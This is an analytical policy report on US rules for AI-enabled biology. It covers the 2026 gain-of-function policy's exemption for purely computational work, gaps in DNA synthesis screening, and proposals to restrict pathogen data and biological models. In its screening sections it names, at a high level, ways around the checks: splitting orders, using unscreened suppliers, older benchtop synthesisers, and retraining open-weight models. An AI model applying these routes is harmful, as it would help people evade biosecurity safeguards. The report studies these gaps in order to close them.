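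This panel partly addresses an objection in Reason (2025) that the 2024 policy let funding agencies such as NIH decide which of their own projects deserved tougher scrutiny. Each year, the panel may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which investigators said their work raised no concern. But the funding agencies set up the panel and can disregard its advice. Reason reported that oversight fully independent of the funding department would require Congress to act.

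Investigators must keep checking their work after it is funded. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If such a change is not recognised and reported, both the investigator and the institution can lose their current federal funding and their eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

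The government also told agencies to state in every award that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. A false statement could therefore lead to a lawsuit as well as a lost grant.

### The clause on computational research

The policy's rules extend to proposals to create or modify a biological agent on the basis of in silico research, including AI design, if the agent would bring the work into either gain-of-function category. Purely computational research, including developing models and software and using them to "design novel forms of biological agents", "is not prohibited by this policy unless ...".

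A project that handles only data falls outside both gain-of-function categories, which require research with a biological agent, so it never reaches the independent panel. But the policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, and institutions with federal life-science funding must check all such research against the policy's definitions. A scientist with a grant to train a genome model would therefore still have to confirm that the project was not dangerous gain-of-function research, and could do so truthfully even if the model's purpose was to predict which mutations make a virus spread faster.

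The policy's definition of negative societal consequences includes an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm. But this hazard counts towards the gain-of-function test only when the research also involves a physical agent.

The exception for entities of concern depends on who does the research and where. According to Huxiu, the policy bars federal funding for researchers in China, among other countries. A project to build a harmless protein model would lose its federal funding if part of the work took place at a Chinese university, even though an American team could keep its grant for a model that designs human viruses.

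The government's other response to AI is a group of officials from several agencies, which OSTP is to convene to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as a new oversight body, which overstates its role, because the policy gives it no power to review or stop a project. The policy also does not name the group's members, set a date for its first meeting or require it to publish anything.

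The group could still influence later versions of the policy, which OSTP must review at least every four years in light of new technology. That may be too slow for AI, because the phage result made part of the National Academies' 2025 assessment outdated within about six months.

Four invented cases show how the clause would work in practice.

### A funded laboratory builds an AI-designed virus

Suppose a university laboratory with an NIH grant uses a genome model to design new versions of an animal virus. The laboratory wants to build the ones the model predicts will infect human cells.

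The policy applies as soon as the laboratory writes its proposal. Changing which species a virus infects is one of the seven outcomes, so if the result could seriously harm society, the laboratory cannot use federal money for the work. If the laboratory wanted a weakened virus for a vaccine, and the ability to infect human cells was only a possible side effect, the proposal could go to the independent panel. Both rules apply whether or not the laboratory uses AI.

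AI could make the panel's judgement harder, though. The test depends on what experts would expect, and experts have little experience with AI-generated genomes. King and colleagues had to build their phages to learn which designs worked. A laboratory might also propose to build several hundred designs at once, and the policy does not specify whether the investigator must judge each separately.

By the time reviewers see the proposal, the designs may already exist as computer files. If the panel approves a changed version of the project, the plan to reduce its risks can include cybersecurity measures and limits on sharing. If the agency refuses funding, no such plan takes effect, and the laboratory keeps any files it already has.

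### A funded university trains a model on virus data

A second team at the same university handles no viruses but has a federal grant to train a model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape antibodies.

This gap exists because the policy regulates biological agents, which are physical, and a model is software. The team needs no independent review and can keep its grant, provided that no entity of concern takes part. This would be the easiest gap in the policy for the government to close, because the project is federally funded and agencies could attach conditions to the grant without a new law, as they already do for laboratory work.

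Many real projects combine computing and laboratory work. If the team made mutant viruses to produce training data, or later built one of the model's designs, those experiments would need the same checks as any others.

The policy has less effect on what happens to the finished model. It has no equivalent of the voluntary 2024 guidance on in silico research. The university could publish the model for anyone to download, and a company without federal funding could then build what the model designed, without the independent panel reviewing either step.

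### A private company does either with its own money

If a company funded entirely by investors builds the virus from the first case, the ban does not apply, because it is a ban on federal funding. The company has no duty to consult the panel or report a surprising result within 24 hours.

The government "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for federal funding and contracts. The warning gives little incentive to a company that wants neither. The select-agent rules would still apply if the company used a listed pathogen. A company that only trains the model from the second case falls outside the policy both because it has no federal money and because it handles no biological agent.

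The government acknowledged the funding gap in the policy's first footnote, writing that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all US entities from doing or funding this research. An interagency group, separate from the one that is to monitor AI, will explore regulations, legislation or other measures for privately funded work.

Congress has not filled the gap. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes three bills from early 2025 on gain-of-function research. One would have barred federal research grants to institutions that do certain kinds of it, and the other two would have created an independent board to approve federal funding. All three would have regulated research through federal funding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the focus on federal funding leaves gaps both in regulation and in what the government knows about laboratories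 without that funding.

A company that accepts any federal life-science money must check all of its life-science research, whoever pays for it, and tell its main federal funder each year about any actual or potential dangerous gain-of-function work. Universities have the same duty.

This goes further than the older rules. In 2022 Boston University faced criticism over a study of a modified coronavirus. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, university officials said the study fell outside the federal rules because it had no federal funding. Today a university in that position would have to report such a study if it met either gain-of-function definition. But the report could arrive after the experiment had finished, and the policy only encourages institutions to plan how to prevent or stop non-federally funded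 work.

### A customer sends an AI-planned experiment to a cloud laboratory

In the last case, a customer asks an AI agent to improve a virus that carries genes into patients' cells as a medical treatment. The agent plans experiments and sends them to a commercial cloud laboratory, where robots carry them out. The agent then uses the results to plan the next experiments. Developers of such treatments often want to change which tissues a virus enters, and the policy lists that change as a potential danger.

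If the customer has a federal grant, the usual duties apply wherever the experiments take place. A private customer without federal money has no such duties and no principal investigator in the policy's sense, and may have no institution to review the work. The policy does not mention cloud laboratories. A cloud laboratory that received federal life-science funds would have to check the research on its premises, which arguably includes its customers' orders, but one without such funds would have no duty under the policy. The gap here is in institutional review as well as funding, because nobody has to assess the experiment as a whole.

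A different problem arises when no human plans the experiments. The policy's test is what relevant experts would expect, whoever planned the experiment, so in principle it still applies when the planner is an AI. But someone has to apply it. If the agent runs several rounds overnight, even a careful investigator with a grant may discover in the morning that the work should have stopped hours earlier. The 24-hour deadline sets how quickly people must report a problem, but does not guarantee that anyone will notice it.

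Laboratories of this kind already exist but still depend on people. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. It has improved a method of making DNA, stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, replaced its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments used only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells or animals. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system. For now, staff have chances to notice a suspicious order, but the policy does not require them to look for one.

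### Accidents outside funded laboratories

Nobody in these four cases wants to hurt anyone. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that research on AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate misuse and paid too little attention to accidents. GovAI expects AI to let more people attempt more ambitious experiments. Some will be what it calls "gray zone" actors, whose intentions are harmless or ambiguous but who work with dangerous materials outside or at the margins of normal safety rules. They include hobbyists, newcomers and laboratories with few resources.

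The argument holds even if AI makes no single experiment more dangerous. If the accident rate stays the same, more experiments will produce more accidents, and inexperienced laboratories may have a higher rate. GovAI accepts that most accidents do less damage than a successful attack would. It does not estimate how many more accidents to expect, and the number would depend largely on how many newcomers handle dangerous organisms. The trial by Hong and colleagues offers limited reassurance, because a person who fails to produce a virus can still spill or mishandle the materials.

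GovAI recommends four first steps. AI developers would ask for proof of biosafety training or similar assurances before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological abilities. A central registry would record accidents and near misses in AI-enabled work. Insurers, investors and grant-makers would consider a laboratory's safety standards before supporting it. Automated laboratories would have physical containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

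Two of these steps could influence private laboratories that have no federal grant, because such laboratories often need insurance, investors or access to a leading AI model. Neither step would affect a self-funded hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model. The proposed stopping conditions would help with the overnight experiments in the last case, because the machines could halt before anyone read the results.

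NIH is also rewriting its general safety rules. Under the draft it published in August 2026, biosafety committees would oversee more kinds of hazard, including pathogens that have not been genetically modified. But NIH (2026) describes the rules as a condition of its awards that would apply to laboratories at institutions it supports, so they would still not cover the unfunded laboratories that concern GovAI.

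### The case for leaving software out

The policy does not explain why it exempts purely computational work, but there are reasonable arguments for the exemption. An AI-generated design can't infect anyone, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone would have to make and test it to learn whether it was useful, or as dangerous as the model predicted. A rule that applies when a laboratory plans to build something focuses reviewers' time on projects that could release a real organism.

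Computational biology is also a large field, and most of it has nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. Models that predict how proteins behave help researchers design drugs, and reviewing every such project would delay useful work. The administration wants more of this research. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and Nextgov reports that biotechnology is one of its priorities. A grant condition would also restrict university scientists while leaving private AI companies free to build the same tools.

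These arguments are strongest when the same funded laboratory designs and builds the organism, because the government can still refuse to fund the dangerous step. They are weaker once a design or model leaves that laboratory, because the policy requires no federal review of a private builder, and the next check may be the company that receives the DNA order. A narrower exemption could still cover ordinary protein research while requiring review of the few models whose purpose is to make human viruses more dangerous. The 2024 guidance had already described such tools, so the government could have used that description as a starting point.

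### Objections from microbiologists

Many researchers who work with pathogens have the opposite complaint, that the policy covers too much. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that ending this work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, wants the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. The government says the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures.

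The projects already on hold give some support to the complaint. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended since 2025 remain on hold, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research also stopped, although it had no direct connection with a pathogen. Agencies identified these projects under the 2025 order, before the new review body existed, so the suspensions do not show how that body will decide. But the policy largely repeats the order's wording, which makes similar disputes likely.

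Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the policy was intended to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. The policy's text does not establish that intent, but the penalties could make researchers cautious anyway. An investigator who fails to recognise that a project has become dangerous could lose five years of funding, so researchers may decide that borderline experiments aren't worth the risk.

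Other critics doubt that the country needs another committee. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap the new panel would fill and who would choose its members. Under the older system, HHS had reviewed only four proposals in seven years, which partly answers her first question.

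Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford University epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive depending on how officials apply it, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. It could be both, for different kinds of work, because agencies may hold up a tuberculosis study that poses little pandemic risk, while a federally funded model for designing viruses needs no independent review.

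### The first deadlines

How officials will apply the policy remains unclear, partly because they appear to have missed its first deadlines. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to set up the independent panel and until 17 November (120 days) to give research institutions detailed guidance. Senior officials also had until 17 November to draw up the list of entities of concern.

By early December the government did not appear to have announced the panel or published the list. The policy calls for the list to be published only "as appropriate", so officials may have completed it without releasing it. NIH's guidance also seems to be late. In late November Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes on a page for its researchers, and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. NIH moved faster on synthetic DNA, issuing instructions on buying it on 13 November,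 eight days after the White House released a separate policy on that subject.

By the next deadline, 16 January 2027, every institution with federal life-science funding must have a review committee and an official contact, and agencies must have added the new terms to their awards. If the guidance has not arrived by then, universities will have to set up their committees without the review standards it was supposed to contain.

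The delay also prolongs the suspension that began in 2025, which lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review process. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* confirms that the projects NIH has identified remain paused. For now, laboratory research in the reviewable category has no working approval process, but a federally funded team that only designs viruses on a computer can continue.

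## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Turning a computer design into a virus requires making its genetic material. Laboratories usually order long stretches of DNA from companies that build them to a requested sequence, though some make DNA on the premises with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. Synthesis screening means checking who orders synthetic DNA or RNA and whether the sequence is dangerous. A supplier can do this whether or not the customer has a federal grant, so screening could cover some of the companies and hobbyists that the July 2026 research policy misses. The White House issued a national screening policy on 5 November 2026, but that policy also depends on federal research money.

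### Why governments focus on the order

The idea of screening DNA orders is about twenty years old. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). That year the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised the government to focus on the point where customers order synthetic DNA.

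AI has strengthened the case for screening, because screening works the same way whether a person or an AI designed the sequence. Developers can put filters on their own models, but they cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Someone who designs a virus with either kind of model still needs the DNA. Mehta and Hopkins report that researchers regard synthesis as the main chokepoint for stopping misuse, and Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, take the same view. The US government issued OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's executive order on AI and presented it as a way to manage AI's risks.

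Screening is more useful against someone who has a design but no sample than against someone who already has a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article drawing on reporting by *Science*.

### How a supplier checks an order

A supplier receives the requested sequence and information about the customer. Software compares the sequence with lists of genes from known pathogens and toxins, and passes any close match to a human reviewer, as *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes. Vaccine researchers also order pathogen genes, so a match doesn't prove bad intent. The reviewer considers whether the customer has a legitimate use, and may ask for a signed statement or other evidence. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supplier can refuse the order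 and report it.

Both halves of the check involve judgement. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that suppliers and regulators use different lists and different rules for when to investigate, so similar orders can get different results. The standards for judging a customer's legitimacy are often vague. An identity check is also better suited to catching an impostor than a scientist at a real institute backed by a state weapons programme.

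Zakaria and colleagues cite a study in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Thirteen of the suppliers belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders, and 12 of those 13 shipped the pieces. The result is a strong argument for having someone outside the company test its screening.

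Zakaria and colleagues report that major suppliers updated their tools after some screening software missed AI-redesigned sequences. Mehta and Hopkins conclude that standards should measure what a tool can detect, because a rule tied to a fixed list of sequences would soon be out of date. Google DeepMind has tried a different approach with SynthID Bio, an early system for marking AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, presents it in *Innovation Enables Responsibility* as a way to give suppliers more confidence in what they ship. But a mark can help only with designs from tools whose developers add it, and an attacker could choose another design tool.

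### The November 2026 policy

The new policy applies to anyone who receives federal life-science research money, directly or through another grant holder. Once its requirements take effect, these recipients may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from "Adherent Suppliers". HHS will work with the Department of Agriculture to keep a public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

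To qualify, a supplier must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) to a verified screener. It must also confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Companies that make DNA, build the machines that make it, or resell either can meet these requirements alone or jointly.

Much of the work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what it must produce:

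- standards for screening orders and verifying customers
- a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them
- common procedures and deadlines for reporting suspicious orders
- tests in which NIST plays the attacker, to see whether screeners and suppliers catch dangerous orders

The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, with the last stage in October 2027. NIST has to finish much of its work well before then, because it can't verify a screener until it has standards, and suppliers can't qualify until they have a verified screener. Yet the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but said NIST had a lot to do in little time and might not get the money.

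A buyer who ignores the policy faces much the same penalties as under the July research policy, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The 2024 framework applied to the same buyers but required less of suppliers. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), suppliers could choose or build their own screening software, and the government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

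| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Those with federal life-science funding | Those with federal life-science funding |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | A screener verified by NIST |
| Proof of compliance | Mainly the supplier's own statement | NIST verification and a public list kept by HHS |
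| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers report concerns they can't resolve |
| Benchtop machines | Controls on who can buy one | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use |

The first stage of the 2024 framework was due to begin on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292 gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 15 months late, by which time the start date for the framework's stricter second stage had also passed. Screening of sequences as short as 50 nucleotides may therefore become a federal requirement a year later than the Biden administration had planned.

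### Regulating buyers and regulating suppliers

Both the framework and the new policy place the main duty on the buyer. A university that uses grant money to buy DNA from an unlisted company breaks the terms of its grant, but the company breaks no rule by selling it. If every supplier had a duty to screen, the company would have to check each order, whoever was paying, and would face the penalty if it didn't.

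This distinction matters because an attacker can choose a supplier that does not screen orders. Scientists with federal grants already answer to employers and biosafety committees and have careers to protect, while an attacker may have none of these constraints. A privately funded company that wants to build an AI-designed virus can also use a supplier that does not screen.

The policy could still make screening more common among private orders. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that 75% of life-science research in the United States has federal funding. A supplier that wants to sell to federally funded researchers must have a verified screener, and it may find screening every order simpler than sorting customers by who funds them.

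However, NTI points out that nothing requires the company to do so. A supplier with only private customers has even less reason to pay for screening. The policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but provides no means of enforcing this. Executive Order 14292 had sought to extend screening further, to research without federal funding.

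A funding condition is also easy to reverse. ARI (2025), an AI policy advocacy group, warned that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken the incentive for companies to invest in screening. It wanted Congress to write the requirement into law, with a process for updating the technical rules without new legislation. The long wait for a replacement framework supports the warning, since suppliers spent those months not knowing how the rules would change.

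### The open letter and the bills

On 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports. The signatories included Nobel laureates, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

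The letter's signatories argued that record-keeping could help investigators spot a pattern across orders that looked harmless one at a time. They also thought that people would be less likely to misuse DNA if they knew someone could trace it. They asked Congress to act during its current session and to set one national standard in place of conflicting laws. Legislators in New York and California have introduced screening bills.

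The AI executives have an obvious reason to support a screening law, since it would reduce the danger from their products while putting the new duties on a different industry. That interest doesn't make them wrong, and the DNA companies that signed would have to carry out those duties themselves.

Congress has considered requiring screening since at least 2023, when Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. ARI (2026) describes it as the first proposal for mandatory screening standards. The leading Senate bill today is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector and say it includes a concrete enforcement mechanism.

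H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, is older and more technical. Representatives Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, and Richard McCormick, a Republican, introduced it in April 2025. As its title suggests, it deals with standards for screening, which the November policy has since assigned to NIST. A law could still make that work more durable, since a later president can withdraw an executive policy.

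NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with H.R. 10197, a House bill that is also bipartisan. The combined bill it prefers would apply to every company that makes or resells synthetic DNA or builds benchtop machines, including on sales to foreign customers. The Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST, part of that department, would test the screeners, including with AI-designed sequences.

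None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. NTI already assumes this and hopes for a law early in the next Congress. Until a law passes, the only nationwide screening requirement expected is the one for federally funded buyers.

### Suppliers abroad

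A law covering every American supplier would still miss most of the world's suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, and the number of companies that screen is a poor guide to the share of orders screened, since a few large suppliers may fill most orders. But even if most orders are screened, a determined buyer can use any supplier that does not screen.

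American buyers give the United States some influence over foreign companies. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that these buyers account for about 30% to 40% of the world's spending on synthetic DNA. They think that rules for companies selling to Americans could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. BGI and Tsingke, two large Chinese suppliers, already belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The European Union has proposed requiring all companies that sell or make synthetic DNA there to screen orders, which would add to the pressure on foreign suppliers.

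The influence of American screening rules abroad depends on whether a foreign supplier wants American customers and whether it applies the same checks at home. A company that sells only in its own region loses nothing by ignoring the rules. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers described little or no screening by the suppliers they used. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of regulation and money, with little sign of active opposition.

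Honest buyers need the published HHS list of approved suppliers to know where they can shop, but the list also narrows the search for someone looking for a supplier outside the system. Monrad and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, want policies to leave an attacker uncertain about which companies might let an order through. If every supplier screened orders, much of the conflict between informing buyers and keeping attackers uncertain would disappear.

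### Benchtop machines and divided orders

Benchtop synthesisers weaken screening because the DNA never passes through a supplier that could check it. The new policy puts the check inside the machine instead. But according to Gronvall, it covers only new machines, so the many already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require them to.

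Doing much more about the older machines would be difficult, because their owners bought them lawfully and the policy gives the government no power to take them. Laboratories will replace them over time, so the gap should shrink if new machines comply with the rules. Machines sold outside the federal system could keep the gap open.

An attacker could also split an order among several suppliers so that none sees the whole order. Esvelt raises this as a weakness of the policy, which sets a minimum length for screening. Chan and colleagues suggest that suppliers share records, which could reveal split orders and repeated suspicious requests. The 2024 framework's second stage would have required suppliers to look for short sequences that a customer could assemble into a dangerous one.

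The 2026 policy may make such patterns easier to find. Several suppliers may use the same verified screener, which could then see orders that no single supplier would see together. The eight-year records would also help investigators after an attack or a failed attempt. But a buyer could still use suppliers with different screeners, so reliable detection would require the screeners to exchange information. Methods for judging short pieces in the context of other orders are at an early stage, according to Zakaria and colleagues.

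Screening is still useful despite these weaknesses, because each extra supplier or unfamiliar machine gives an attacker more chances to make a mistake or attract attention. In the 2025 trial, few novices could complete the laboratory work even when given the materials. The extra effort matters less for a skilled group. Monrad and colleagues accept that some dangerous orders will get through. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

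### Cost and confidentiality

Companies that already screen complain about the cost, which is mostly a reason to extend the rules. Screening takes staff and software and can delay orders, so a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete at this disadvantage. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, which would require their domestic competitors to screen too.

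Small suppliers have more reason to worry than large ones, which can spread the cost of compliance over many orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the largest firms. Their remedy is independent screening services, which would spare small suppliers from building their own systems, and public NIST standards that any screening company could meet. They also caution that requiring outside screening before enough reliable services exist could shrink the market. This is a reason for the government to fund NIST properly and phase in any wider screening requirement.

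Screening will also burden buyers. Esvelt expects the policy to greatly increase biosafety officers' workload, and false alarms could delay legitimate research. Even so, Zakaria and colleagues cite studies for the United Kingdom and the European Union in which the likely benefits of screening outweighed its costs. The benefits are harder to estimate than the costs because they depend on how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one.

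Screening also raises objections about confidentiality. A drug company's DNA order can reveal what it is developing. Under the policy, outside screeners would examine such orders, suppliers would keep the records for years, and federal authorities would receive some of them. One reply is that the supplier must see the sequence anyway to make it. Rules could also limit who may read the records and for what purpose. Sharing records between suppliers is more sensitive because it could reveal one company's customers to another. Some proposals would give legal protection to companies that share warnings.

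The reply is weakest for benchtop machines. A laboratory may have bought one partly to keep its designs from outsiders, but under the new policy a verified screener will have to approve most of the DNA it makes. Allowing more offline work would protect those designs better but give up some of the control that the government has just added.

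## Proposals to regulate biological models, data and tools directly

Synthesis screening begins when someone orders DNA. Several recent proposals would apply earlier, while a design is still on a computer. They would extend the idea behind DURC oversight from experiments to software.

The concept of dual-use research of concern (DURC) is hard to apply to biological models. DURC reviewers asked what one planned experiment would probably produce, but a model has no single result. Pannu (2025), a physician and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told a House subcommittee that a model able to design a harmless virus for delivering gene therapy could also help design one that escapes vaccines. Anyone with a copy of a model can also run it again or train it further after an experiment would have ended.

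*Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026) adapts the review that institutions use for DURC to AI work with biological sequences, but relies largely on scientists and institutions to govern themselves. Other proposals focus on what a government could control, such as the data a model learns from, the model itself or access to it.

### Restricting the training data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. These don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

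| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data | Open to anyone |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics enter new species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with verified identities and hardware keys |
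| 3 | Data on what makes human-infecting viruses spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use, within a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, virulent or immune-evasive than natural strains | Advance screening, within a secure research environment with the tightest monitoring |

The upper levels consist mostly of functional data, which record what a sequence does, such as how tightly a mutated viral protein binds to human antibodies. In a secure research environment, scientists would send their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY service already handles health records this way. A team that trained a model on the most hazardous data would have to leave the model's weights (its trained parameters) in the secure environment.

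The rules would cover only newly created data, so the virus sequences now in public databases would stay public. They would apply to every scientist, including those without federal funding. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, and a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. During a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

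The case for these controls rests on results from models trained without some virus data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The genome model Evo 2, trained without viruses that infect complex organisms, did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

The exclusion did not last, however, because Evo 2 is an open-weight model that others can retrain. Researchers, including some who wrote the data proposal, trained it further on sequences from human-infecting viruses. The retrained model was better than the original at predicting such sequences and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. These tests covered only prediction, and nobody used the model to make a virus, but they show that excluding data from an open model is a safeguard only while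 those data are hard to get.

The sequences were probably already public, in which case the proposal would not have prevented this retraining. Its value depends on how much future models will need functional data that nobody has produced yet. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data matter most, because it is hard to tell from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a body. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the proposal's levels would need revision if large models can learn enough from sequences.

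Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the DURC policies for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", but they define their own levels by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn. The Board would have to replace that phrase with specific viral families, data types and quantities before a laboratory could apply the rules consistently.

### Choosing which models to regulate

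Pannu, who also co-wrote the data proposal, proposed a plan for regulating the models themselves in December 2025. Congress would authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, to define the narrow set of biological models that could endanger society. CAISI would define this set using a list of "capabilities of concern" modelled on the DURC categories, which could include the ability to design more transmissible variants of a pandemic virus. CAISI would revisit the list at least every six months, whereas OSTP must review the July 2026 research policy only every four years.

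CAISI would also develop tests to run before a model's release and link the results to safety standards. Pannu suggests that if a model could reliably design working viruses of many kinds, the standards might require its developer to withhold the code or the weights.

Developers of biological models adopt few safeguards voluntarily. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, cites a review of about 370 such models by the research group Epoch AI. Fewer than 3% of the models' publications documented any safeguard, such as a safety evaluation, an access control or the exclusion of risky data. The large AI companies do test their general-purpose models for biological risk, but they can change their own rules. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause under certain conditions with reporting and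 plans for reducing risk.

The Belfer Center report would give CAISI broader powers than Pannu proposes. CAISI would write binding rules for models that cross set thresholds of computing power and capability, inspect companies' internal safety processes and impose fines. Its biological tests would ask whether a model can:

- produce workable instructions for making or modifying a pathogen
- help non-experts past the practical skills they lack
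- improve a pathogen's delivery, virulence or ability to evade immunity
- get around existing safety and security controls

The report would extend these rules to models below the general computing threshold if they have dangerous biological abilities or were trained on biological data. Taken literally, the data criterion would cover most models in computational biology, including those that only predict the shapes of ordinary proteins. Pannu's narrower list is a better way to decide which models to restrict.

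Both plans depend on tests that mostly don't exist yet. Pannu says that experts don't fully share an understanding of which capabilities are dangerous or how to measure them. A regulator can't build a model's virus designs to see whether they are deadly, so it would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how well the model predicts the effects of known mutations.

### What a computing threshold misses

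Most existing rules start with the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because counting them is much easier than testing what the model can do. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold few biological models come close to.

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each letter, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The rough cost estimates below assume $2 million per 10²⁴ operations, about the cost of renting 2024-era chips at $2 to $3 an hour. They exclude staff, data and failed attempts.

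| Model or threshold | Training operations | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 federal reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | $200,000 |
| Largest version of Evo 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |
| Threshold that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 | 10²⁵ | $20 million |
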